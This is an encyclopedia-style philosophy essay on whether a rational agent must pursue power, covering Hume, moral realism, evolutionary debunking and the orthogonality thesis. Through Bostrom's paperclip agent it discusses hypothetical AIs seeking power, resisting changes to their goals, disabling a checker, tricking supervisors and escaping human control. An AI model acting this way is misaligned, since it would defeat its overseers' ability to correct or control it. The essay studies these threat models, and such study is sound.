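# Moral realism, consequentialism and the question of whether a rational agent must pursue power

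## What it means for an agent to have goals, be rational and know moral facts

Practical rationality is the capacity to work out what to do and to act on the result. Some philosophers hold that it governs only how agents pursue their aims, while others hold that it also governs which aims they should have. The dispute dates back at least to David Hume in the eighteenth century. It became practical this century, when researchers began to ask what a machine far more intelligent than any human would try to do. If reason or moral knowledge leads every sufficiently intelligent agent towards good aims, such a machine might behave well whatever its builders intended. If not, its conduct depends on the aims it starts with, and several researchers argue that nearly all possible aims would give it a reason to seek power.

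An imaginary agent from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) recurs throughout this debate. It is a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal, and it would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It has this goal because well-meaning programmers made a mistake, and nothing in the story makes it stupid or malicious.

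The case raises three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the agent, as it got better at thinking, would come to find paperclips pointless and take up another goal. The second is whether learning that it is wrong to turn people into paperclips would change what the agent pursues. The third is whether wanting only paperclips gives the agent a reason to gain control over mines, money and governments.

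### Goals and the means to them

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. If an agent's final goal is to make paperclips, then getting steel and electricity are instrumental goals. The same goal can be final for one agent and instrumental for another. Most people want to survive for its own sake, while the paperclip agent might want to survive only so that it can make more paperclips.

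Instrumental rationality is skill in choosing means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. Calling an action "rational" can mean that it coheres with the agent's desires and beliefs, or that the agent has a reason to do it, in the sense that something counts in favour of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) illustrates the difference with a madman who wants above all to set off a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it. Pressing the button would cohere with his desires and beliefs. On desire-based theories he also has a reason to press it, because reasons come from what an agent wants. On value-based theories he presumably does not, because reasons come from what is worth bringing about. Only coherence matters for the question about power, since factories would serve the paperclip agent's goal whether or not that goal is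 worth pursuing.

"Intelligence" usually has the same thin meaning in this debate. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) uses it to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, because these are the skills that matter for forecasting what a system will do. A machine can have these skills and be very powerful while failing every moral standard.

Most choices involve uncertainty, and the standard account of how to make them is expected utility theory. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act A is the utility U of each possible outcome o, multiplied by the probability of that outcome if the agent does A, all added up:

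EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered has utility 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of preference is the same, but taking the umbrella gives 4 and leaving it gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. What an agent should do therefore depends on how strongly it prefers one outcome to another as well as on how it ranks them.

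If the paperclip agent's utility rises in proportion to the number of paperclips, a one-in-ten chance of a trillion is worth a hundred times as much to it as a certain billion, so it will take gambles that a more easily satisfied agent would refuse. Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires maximising at all. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, note that people who seem perfectly rational often settle for a good enough outcome when they know a better one is available.

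They also point out that talk of maximising can become empty. If an observer infers an agent's preferences from its behaviour alone, almost anything the agent does will count as maximising its expected utility. Even a stone, for example, would count as maximising the utility of lying still. Attributing a goal to an agent supports predictions only if we also assume something about how the agent chooses, for instance that it would change its behaviour if it learned of a better way to reach the same result.

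### Whether an end can be irrational

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume gave the classic argument that reason can help us reach our ends but cannot set them. He thought reasoning either compares ideas, as in mathematics, or traces causes and effects, and that neither moves anyone who does not already care about something. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt, and the arithmetic only shows him how much he needs. Reason alone cannot produce an action, so it cannot oppose a passion either, since that would take an impulse in the other direction. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

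He also argued that a belief can be false because it is a kind of copy of the world, whereas a passion copies nothing and so cannot conflict with the truth. People call a passion unreasonable in only two cases: when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when someone acts on it by means that will not work. Even then the fault lies in the judgment. This is the basis of his notorious remark that it is not against reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of a finger. If the paperclip agent wanted paperclips because it believed they cured a disease, better information would remove the wish. But if it wants paperclips for their own sake, the wish rests on no belief that could turn out to be false.

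The modern "Humean" position differs a little from Hume's own. Fehige's *Instrumentalism* defines it as the doctrine that the choice of means can be more or less rational but the ends themselves cannot. Hume may not have accepted even the claim about means. John Broome imagines someone who knows that the hotel is on fire, knows that the window is the only way out, intends to live, and sits on the windowsill singing. This person has no false belief, so is not irrational by Hume's own test, yet the behaviour looks plainly irrational. Many scholars now read Hume as a sceptic about practical reason altogether, and the "Humean" view as a later construction that keeps only the requirement to take the means to one's ends.

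Rationalists think some ends are irrational in themselves. Their best-known example is Derek Parfit's imaginary hedonist, who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care at all about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest ache on a Wednesday. He makes no factual mistake and plans consistently, but Parfit held that his preference is irrational because the day of the week is no reason to care less about pain. Kantians raise a different objection. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that we are required to take the means to our ends only if some norms direct us to adopt certain ends.

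Part of the case for the Kantian complaint is that if adopting an end were enough to give someone a reason to take the means, people could create reasons out of nothing. The madman, for example, would gain a reason to press the button simply by deciding on a war. A common reply, which Wallace and Kiesewetter set out, is that rationality requires only that one either take the means or give up the end. This requirement doesn't give the madman a reason to press the button, but it does little to change the paperclip agent, which would be equally coherent whether it kept making paperclips or stopped wanting them.

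If the rationalists are right that a final goal of making paperclips is as irrational as indifference to Tuesdays, then an agent with that goal is open to criticism. To conclude that the agent would change its goal, we must also assume that an agent good at prediction and planning would notice the defect and respond to it. Bostrom takes no side on whether Parfit's hedonist, who is indifferent to Tuesdays, is irrational. He claims only that the hedonist need not be unintelligent.

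### Moral facts and moral knowledge

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) uses a broader definition, which requires only that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* describes three main rivals to the narrower view. Non-cognitivists think that moral judgments do not aim at truth. For A. J. Ayer, to call stealing wrong was roughly to say "Stealing!" in a tone of disapproval. Error theorists think that moral judgments aim at truth but are never true, much as atheists think about claims that God loves us. Non-objectivists, including many constructivists, accept moral facts but think that these depend on us, as the price of a diamond does.

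The question about morality depends on which metaethical view is correct. If non-cognitivists are right, there is no moral fact for the paperclip agent to discover, and if it sincerely judged murder wrong, it would already have an attitude against murder. If error theorists are right, an agent that knew everything would know that no moral claim is true. If moral facts depend on human attitudes, the agent could learn them as it learns prices. The question is clearest under realism, because there are then moral facts for the agent to know that hold whatever it wants.

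Moral realism does not guarantee that anyone knows the moral facts, however. If those facts do not depend on our minds, we could all be mistaken about them. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would do ethics better than people to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning and weighing evidence. He added that its designers would choose its original motivations.

An agent may know what is right without aiming at it. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, distinguishes three capacities that an AI would need before we could credit it with an ethics of its own. It would have to derive moral principles as well as apply those it was given, intend to do what is right by those principles, and revise them when it found them inconsistent. An agent with the first capacity but not the second could conclude that an act is wrong and do it anyway. The debate over moral internalism is mainly about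 whether such an agent is possible, since internalists hold that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation, or a reason, to do it.

### Two senses of "consequentialist"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines consequentialism as the view that moral properties such as rightness depend only on consequences. The best-known version, classic utilitarianism, holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total of pleasure minus pain for everyone it affects. If the agent promised to do something else, that promise matters only through the effects of breaking it.

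AI researchers often use "consequentialist" to describe a way of choosing actions. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Consequentialist cognition* defines a consequentialist as an agent that picks actions because it predicts they will lead to outcomes it prefers. A chess program that searches many moves ahead is a consequentialist only about the chessboard. A person can plan from a winning move to prize money to a hired car to a pint of milk, and this wider kind of planning is what makes an agent interesting or dangerous. Yudkowsky distinguishes both from systems that only appear to plan. A program that learned Pong by trial and error may not predict what its paddle will do, and may just repeat whatever won before.

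A burglar who wants a painting watches the house for a week, learns when the owners go out, compares the risk of an alarm at the front door with the risk at the back, and chooses the way in that gives her the best chance. She selects every step for its expected result, so she is a consequentialist in Yudkowsky's sense, but she need not be one in the moral sense. She may have no moral opinions, or she may steal the painting despite believing that theft is wrong because it violates the owner's rights, however much good the painting might do elsewhere, which is a belief that utilitarians reject. Conversely, a convinced utilitarian may get through most days on habit and hardly ever work out the results of anything. From here on, "consequentialism" will mean the moral theory, and an agent that plans by results will be called an outcome-directed agent.

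The paperclip agent is purely outcome-directed, but it need not hold any moral theory. The encyclopedia's entry mentions the absurd theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas, and counts it as consequentialist on a broad definition. Replacing goats with paperclips gives a theory by which the agent always tries to act rightly, but the agent can make paperclips without believing that making them is right.

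### How the answers combine

The agent is dangerous if neither intelligence nor moral knowledge would stop it from wanting paperclips and wanting paperclips gives it a reason to seek power. More intelligence would then make it better at getting what it wants, and a thorough understanding of ethics would mainly help it predict which of its plans people will resist.

If enough intelligence brought moral knowledge, and moral knowledge brought a motive strong enough to override every other, then enough intelligence would change an agent's goal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, would then be false. Anyone who accepts the thesis must therefore reject at least one of these two links. An agent might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts, or it might grasp them but have a stronger desire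 for paperclips. Even if both links hold, an agent could become capable of great harm before it became intelligent enough to know that the harm was wrong.

If an agent's goal were harmless in itself and gave it no reason to seek power, the agent might be eccentric but would not be dangerous, however clever it was and however indifferent to morality. An agent with a harmful goal could be dangerous without seeking power if it already had enough to achieve that goal, as a madman would be if he could already launch nuclear weapons.

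The case is harder when moral knowledge changes the agent's goal and the new goal also gives it a reason to seek power. Whether the agent is then safe depends on what morality requires. If rightness depends only on consequences, an agent that has given up making paperclips to promote everyone's well-being may still want control of mines, money and governments. But morality may include constraints, which are rules against certain kinds of act that hold even when breaking them would produce a better outcome. In that case, the same agent could see how useful power would be and still refuse to take it by force or fraud.

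## Can any level of intelligence go with any final goal?

Bostrom gave the orthogonality thesis its name and standard wording in 2012. He wrote that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ...", so that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. On a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, each point stands for a possible agent, and an increase in intelligence doesn't require a change of goal. For example, strong and weak chess programs have the same goal, and if a programmer reversed the scoring in a strong one, the same search would look for the quickest way to lose.

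The thesis depends on defining "intelligence" narrowly, as skill in finding means to ends. If the word also implied having sensible aims, the thesis would be false by definition. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, answers philosophers who prefer the broader definition by pointing out that it changes nothing in practice, since a machine that could enclose a star in solar collectors would be just as powerful if we didn't call it intelligent.

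Bostrom thinks we resist the thesis because we picture other minds as versions of our own. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical, and human minds are only a small part of the range of possible minds. Even an alien would have evolved, so we could expect it to care about food, injury and perhaps its young. An AI need not care about any of these, and might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate digits of pi forever. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like these than one with human-like values.

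The words "more or less" in the thesis allow for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for a complex goal, and an agent that urgently wants to be stupid, and can modify itself, won't stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, says the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, including indirect ones such as impressing people who would like the agent to be less efficient. He also excludes goals so complicated that the agent would need five planets' worth of material to write them down, or twenty years to check what they were. He allows impossible goals, so a highly intelligent agent could want to disprove a basic rule of logic, even though it would fail.

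None of this rules out the paperclip agent, whose goal is simple and makes no mention of intelligence.

### Possible, buildable and likely

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for claims of very different strength. The weakest is that logic and physics allow a brilliant mind that wants only paperclips. A stronger claim is that people could build such a mind, on purpose or by accident. The strongest is that intelligence and goals will be unrelated in the AI systems people actually build, so most of these systems will probably want something strange. The name suggests this last reading because "orthogonal" can mean "uncorrelated".

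Bostrom claimed only that such combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. He added in a footnote that even someone who knew how to make a superintelligence might find it hard to give it any particular goal. Armstrong also discusses which agents people could build, and his claims about them became more cautious. In an earlier draft, *General purpose intelligence*, he argued that if we could build superintelligent AIs at all, we could build them with more or less any goals. In the published paper, he says that his arguments make this kind of claim more likely but don't prove it for agents we could build. He defends a weaker claim about those agents, that high intelligence constrains their possible goals extremely little.

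Arbital adds that, on the strong form of the thesis, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can make them at least as efficiently as we would if aliens offered us a fortune for each one. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and we would not neglect other needs, such as eating. The agent does not need a defect that stops it from noticing how pointless paperclips are. This matters because a paperclip agent that could exist only with such a defect might be too limited to threaten anyone.

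Arguments that AI is dangerous need different versions of the thesis, depending on what they conclude. To show that we can't rely on intelligence to make a machine good, it is enough that people could build a clever machine with bad goals, including by mistake. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the thesis in this modest way. Training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare, so developers shouldn't be extremely confident before they release it that it won't seek power. An argument that disaster is probable needs a claim about how likely bad goals are, which can't be established by showing which minds are possible. Developers aim at particular goals, and how often they succeed depends on their training methods.

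Several critics accept that a paperclip agent is possible but doubt that anything like it would arise. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay, argues that competition would eliminate it. "Paperclip" is a rough human concept, so the agent would have to keep redefining it as its understanding of physics improved, while defending a goal that it knew was an accident of its training. Rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake would not have this burden. However, the essay doesn't estimate how large the burden is, and a paperclip agent could pursue science in order to make more paperclips. The essay also concedes that such an agent might win early and suppress its rivals. Even if the essay is right, the winners would be devoted to becoming more intelligent and might not care whether humans survived.

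More hopefully, moral and intellectual abilities may grow together. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects any sharp separation between intelligence and values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, citing the cognitive deficits of psychopaths among other evidence. Dung observes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that this is strictly compatible with Bostrom's thesis, since an immoral superintelligence could be possible but rare. Still, if moral ability brought moral goals with it, the argument that superintelligence would be dangerous would be weaker.

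### Hume's support, and doing without it

If Hume was right that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone, nothing the paperclip agent learns will by itself give it a new final goal. Bostrom uses this point to answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire certain beliefs, for example about what is good, and that these beliefs would motivate it.

But he doesn't want the thesis to depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs do motivate people without the help of any desire, the paperclip agent might want paperclips so much that such beliefs wouldn't change what it did, as a smoker's craving can defeat her belief that she ought to stop. It might also be extremely intelligent and never acquire those beliefs. Or it might be so alien that nothing inside it worked like a human belief or desire, so a theory of how human beliefs motivate wouldn't apply to it.

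The thesis could be true in these ways even if Hume was wrong, but that doesn't show that it is true. A philosopher who thinks that full moral knowledge always prevails over other motives will deny that the desire for paperclips could outweigh it. It is also hard to see how a superintelligence that outdid us in practically every field, including ethics, could fail to acquire moral beliefs if there are moral truths to learn. The alien planner avoids both problems. Chess programs do plan without anything like a moral belief, but only about chess.

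Arbital's version of Hume's idea makes the alien planner easier to imagine. "How many paperclips would there be if I did this?" is a question of fact, and so is "Which action would lead to the most paperclips?" An agent could choose all its actions using only the answers to such questions. If it took people apart for their atoms, it would do so without any opinion about what human life was worth. On this picture, the thesis doesn't imply that all goals are equally good, because the agent's behaviour is evidence about how to make paperclips and not about ethics.

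Arbital also argues from the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and the claim that at least one of them has some odd property has that many chances to be true. But the same reasoning suggests that some minds believe that 2 + 2 = 5, and we would expect those minds to be feeble. The argument from numbers is therefore weak without some reason to think that strange goals, unlike false beliefs, do not make a mind less capable. The argument about questions of fact provides a reason, since wanting paperclips need not make an agent's predictions worse in the way that bad arithmetic would.

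### Trying to construct the agents

Armstrong sets metaethics aside and tries to specify agents with arbitrary goals. He begins with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises whatever reward signal its designer chooses. The reward can be based on any goal whose achievement we can measure. In theory, no other agent gets significantly more reward than AIXI, but no computer could run it.

To get from AIXI to a machine that could exist, Armstrong imagines giving a super-agent like AIXI some goal G and the task of designing an ordinary machine to pursue G in our world. If the super-agent can do this, then an agent with goal G is physically possible. Anyone who denies that such an agent can exist must also hold that a human society would fail to build one, even with a million years, vast resources and a strong wish to succeed. That sounds implausible, but the thought experiment doesn't show that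 the super-agent would succeed. If no efficient machine could have goal G, even a perfect designer would fail. Still, the argument puts pressure on Armstrong's opponents to say which goals are impossible, and why.

His argument about human-level AI starts from the variety of human goals. Great scientists have included the humanitarian Charles Darwin, the vindictive Isaac Newton and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological weapons programme in the Second World War. Human beings in general have included saints, serial killers and people who enjoyed public executions. If we can build a human-level AI, we can presumably build one with any goal that some human has had, if only by making a digital copy of that person's brain.

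To go beyond human goals, Armstrong points out that a man with a gun to his head will work hard at almost any task, without becoming any cleverer or stupider. A programmer could build the same kind of threat into a single system. A clever component has survival as its only goal, and a simple component counts the paperclips the system has made and threatens to erase the clever one if there are too few. The system as a whole then pursues paperclips. The obvious weakness is that the clever component has a reason to disable the checker, and the cleverer it is, the more likely it is to succeed. Armstrong accepts a similar limit when he imagines a committee of human-level AIs supervising a superintelligence, which fails if the superintelligence can trick any committee.

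He distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for superintelligence. In the first, which he calls incompleteness, no superintelligence we build could have goals from certain large categories. In the second, which he calls convergence, all the superintelligences we build would end up with one of a few goals. He thinks convergence is very unlikely, because an AI's goal would have to drift even though builders who wanted a particular goal were doing all they could to prevent it. He finds incompleteness harder to dismiss.

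His best argument concerns an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Suppose someone connects an oracle to a human-level AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The AI asks the oracle which of its options would produce the most paperclips, and takes that one. Together they act as a superintelligent paperclip agent. Every superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions, so anyone who thinks a superintelligent paperclip agent is impossible has to explain why only agents with better goals can have this ability. The reply that a good enough oracle would have become moral and would refuse to help assumes that skill at prediction brings moral motives with it, which is the point in dispute.

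These arguments still leave room for doubt about efficient machines that people could build. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on the Arbital entry, objected to readers who gave the thesis a 99 per cent chance of being true. Powerful systems might, for example, be able to stably pursue only goals about their own sensory input, because that is all their training can properly supervise. Christiano thought that if some goals are impossible, human values are much more likely to be among them than making paperclips. If human values were impossible as goals, the thesis would be false and the danger from AI would be greater.

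### The charge of equivocation

So far, intelligence has meant skill at pursuing goals. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for danger also relies on a richer meaning. They reconstruct the case as follows:

- Control premise: people may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
- Orthogonality premise: an agent could have any goals, however intelligent it was.
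- Conclusion: a superintelligent AI might bring about human extinction.

They accept both premises only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the control premise, a superintelligence is something like us but much better at virtually everything, so it has general intelligence. In the orthogonality premise, intelligence is only the ability to find means to a given goal, which they call instrumental intelligence. If so, the argument is invalid for the same reason as "Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark," which uses "light" in two senses.

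The natural way to repair the argument is to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. Suppose it means general intelligence. Humans can ask whether a goal is worth having, and someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that as a waste of a life. An intellect that greatly exceeds ours should be able to do the same. Müller and Cannon conclude that, on this reading, the orthogonality premise is not credible without substantial new arguments.

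Now suppose that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Computers play the board game Go far better than any human, but this skill threatens nobody because they consider only what happens on the board. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon compare the change to the difference between a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, and a general, who has to keep working out which battles matter. They see no reason why a program that had come this far wouldn't go on to ask whether winning at Go was important. They find it arbitrary to suppose, as those who fear such a program do, that it could think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning" but not that some things matter more than Go.

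They don't conclude that AI is safe, since a machine with great instrumental intelligence could do enormous damage if people designed or used it badly. This concession weakens their objection more than they allow. An AI would escape human control through skill at strategy, persuasion and engineering, and it could have these skills without asking whether its goal was worthwhile. Even if "general intelligence" includes ethical reflection by definition, the control premise doesn't depend on such reflection.

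### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals. He rejects the idea that it might adopt a new goal and fail to act on it, because he uses "goal" to mean whatever an AI acts to achieve. He says it would often think about its instrumental goals, but leaves open how often it would question its final goal. His argument depends on the claim that it would hardly ever change its final goal when it did question it.

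If the paperclip agent wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it needs a standard for comparing goals. It has not changed its goal yet, so its standard is the number of paperclips, and an agent that preserved ecosystems would usually make fewer of them. But the agent would switch goals if it expected that to result in more paperclips. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it found unless the agent switched to preserving ecosystems, and promise to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips if it did.

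Häggström's answer to the complaint about arbitrary lines is less convincing. He says that the Go program can consider any thought that humans can, but that intelligence also involves rejecting false ones, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. He argues that for an agent that wants only to win at Go, "negative utility" means winning fewer games, so it is false that killing everyone has negative utility if the number of wins stays the same. But Müller and Cannon meant that killing everyone is bad, and wanting to win at Go doesn't make that false. Häggström is more convincing when he gives the claim a meaning that doesn't depend on the agent's goal, for instance that killing everyone would reduce the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. The program could work out that this was true and still kill everyone, because its only goal is to win at Go.

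### Whether reflection supplies a motive

Dung makes the same point more directly. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with a superintelligence being better than anyone at moral reasoning. An agent that wrote the best ethics papers might still not want to follow their advice. The ability to reconsider a goal also does not create a desire to change it. Most people can give away everything they own, and can follow the arguments for doing so, but do not want to.

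Humans sometimes revise their deepest goals, though, which raises the question of why a superintelligence wouldn't. Dung suggests that our true final goals may be drives such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. He adds that many AI systems may get their goals from a training process that doesn't depend on their reasoning, and that our goals may not depend on our reasoning either. The comparison with drives is strained, because people also give up religions, careers and political causes that they seemed to value for their own sake.

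Müller and Cannon themselves remark that we often reflect on our goals when one conflicts with another, and this is a better explanation. A woman who gives up an ambition so that she can look after her father already cared about him, and she is judging one thing she wants by another. Häggström adds that people often don't know what their final goals are, and try several until one seems to fit. An agent with a single, clear final goal, by contrast, has nothing else it cares about by which to judge that goal inadequate.

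The argument therefore relies heavily on the assumption that the agent has a single, clear goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent paperclip agent couldn't see that another goal was worthier. Häggström answered that an agent that did so would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips, only of making them until something worthier came along. He admits that this is a little circular, because it assumes that an agent can have paperclips as a stable final goal. An agent with several goals, or with a vague wish to do something worthwhile, could well change its goals after reflection. That matters for what real systems are likely to do, but the claim about possibility requires only one possible agent whose goal would not change.

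The paperclip agent may not need a reason to keep its goal in order to resist changing it. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goal, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so doesn't fail to take the means to it. But even if the agent could stop wanting paperclips without being irrational, something would still have to move it to stop.

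Müller and Cannon are right that a general intelligence could reflect on its goals, but this isn't enough to refute the orthogonality premise. Dung argues that a critic would have to show that an agent can't have, or can't learn, certain problem-solving abilities unless it has particular final goals. Häggström accepts that his own reply would mostly fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and learning them compelled the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds. If it did, the paperclip agent could acquire a motive for giving up paperclips that didn't come from its desire for them.

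## Would knowing moral facts make an agent act on them?

Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, looked for weaknesses in Bostrom's account of AI goals from four directions, one of which was moral realism. Dung reconstructs the argument from realism roughly as follows:

- Realism: there are objective moral truths.
- Knowledge: these truths are knowable, so a superintelligence would know them.
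- Motivation: necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is motivated to do it.
- Conclusion: a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

Häggström thought none of the challenges in that paper came close to being conclusive. He later remarked on how benign the universe would have to be for this challenge to succeed. The laws of nature would have to allow matter to become intelligent and also guarantee that anything intelligent enough tried to make the world better.

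Most specialists accept the first premise. Dung reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers, 65.35 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 25.88 per cent towards anti-realism. The other two premises are more doubtful.

### Whether a superintelligence would know the moral facts

How easily an agent could learn moral facts depends partly on what kind of facts they are. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, distinguishes two kinds of moral realist. Naturalists identify moral properties with natural ones, as water is identified with H2O, while non-naturalists think that moral facts are irreducible and cause nothing. If the naturalists are right and goodness is, say, the amount of pleasure there is, a superintelligence could measure it like anything else, but it is hard to see why the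 result would motivate it to act. If the non-naturalists are right, moral facts may have more authority, but an agent can't detect them by their effects.

Street's paper contains the best-known evolutionary debunking argument, which uses the origin of our values to question whether we have any reason to trust them. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) explains the idea with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have any good reason to hold it. Debunkers think natural selection shaped our values in a similar way.

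People nearly everywhere think they should look after their children, return favours and punish those who harm them. Street explains this by saying that ancestors with these tendencies left more descendants. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel called upon to kill other men's infants, and women might not hold it against them. A realist has to explain how natural selection relates to moral truth, and Street argues that neither possible answer is acceptable.

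If the forces that shaped our values have no relation to the moral facts, our values could match those facts only by luck. A natural objection is that people have spent thousands of years reflecting on their values and correcting them. Street answers that we can only test some value judgements against others, so if most of them are wrong, the ones we use as tests are likely to be wrong too.

Street thinks there is a simpler explanation for our moral judgements than that natural selection favoured people who could recognise moral truths. The judgement that one ought to return a favour links a situation to a useful response, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Making that judgement helped our ancestors whether or not it was true, so biologists don't need moral truths to explain why we make it.

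Street concludes that realism is false and that value depends on our attitudes. If she is right, there are no moral facts of the kind Häggström's argument requires. A realist could instead accept her argument and admit that we know very little about morality, but then there is no good reason to think that a superintelligence would know the moral facts.

Realists have several replies. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts, and argues that the three main objections fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists have a defensible position whether or not a particular claim about value, such as "pain is bad", is true. If pain is bad, then creatures that evolved to avoid it, and so came to think it bad, arrived at a truth by luck. If it isn't, many of our values are mistaken, and realists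 should admit it. This may reassure humans, but a machine that has never felt pain and started with different values wouldn't have had the same luck.

Another common reply is that Street's argument proves too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, explains the objection that if evolution undermines realism about reasons for action, it also undermines realism about reasons for belief. It is much harder to accept that what we ought to believe depends on our attitudes than to accept the same about what we ought to do. In machines, though, training would tend to correct poor weighing of evidence, because it leads to bad predictions and failed tasks. Training might not correct false moral beliefs, because a machine could hold them and still do well on everything its builders measure.

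Dale and Saad think debunking arguments are least plausible when they target all our values at once, since we may do better to reject such an argument than to give up so many beliefs. Other philosophers target only some values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, for instance, argue that evolution undercuts egoism but not impartial benevolence. Dale and Saad also point out that even an unsound debunking argument might lead an AI to change its values.

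A superintelligence did not evolve, but Street's argument could still apply to it because some other process would have shaped its values. If it learned them from human writing, it would have inherited values that natural selection influenced. If its builders rewarded it for making paperclips, its values would come from a process with even less connection to the moral truth. It could learn everything about how human morality evolved and correct for our biases, but it would have to use some value judgements to correct the others. Greater intelligence would help it make its values consistent, but this would not change an agent that valued only paperclips, because its values would already be consistent.

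The knowledge premise is nonetheless hard to reject for anyone who thinks people already know some moral facts. If we know that cruelty is wrong, a machine that can read everything we have written and follow our arguments should be able to learn it too. For those who accept the premise, the rest of the argument depends on whether knowing moral facts would motivate the machine to act on them.

### What internalists and externalists believe

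Internalism can be a claim about reasons or about motives. Only the version about motives helps Häggström's argument, because an agent can have a reason and ignore it. Philosophers disagree about how reliable the link between judgement and motive is:

- Strong internalism: a sincere moral judgement always comes with some motivation, whoever makes it.
- Conditional internalism: the motivation is guaranteed only for people who meet some further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational.
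- Defeasible internalism: the judgement normally motivates, but stronger desires can override the motivation, and depression or weakness of will can defeat it.
- Externalism: a moral judgement moves someone only if she also has a suitable desire, such as a wish to be a good person, and she could lack any such desire.

These views can overlap. A strong internalist, for example, can accept that other desires often win.

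The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) illustrates the case for internalism with Jones, who thinks abortion is wrong and joins protests outside a clinic. Her friend Thomson persuades her that it is permissible. We would expect Jones to stop protesting, at least if she is good and strong-willed. Internalists can explain this easily because they think a change in moral judgement brings a change in motive. Michael Smith argues that externalists can explain it only by supposing that Jones has a general desire to do whatever is right. He thinks this misdescribes good people, who help their friends because they care about them rather than because helping is right.

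Externalists reply that a good person can both want to do what is right and care about others for their own sake. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir adds that someone may first help a stranger out of a desire to be moral, and then come to care about him for his own sake. Whoever is right about Jones, both sides can agree that good, strong-willed people like her tend to do what they think is right. An externalist will add that an agent built to want only paperclips lacks the desire that leads such people to do so.

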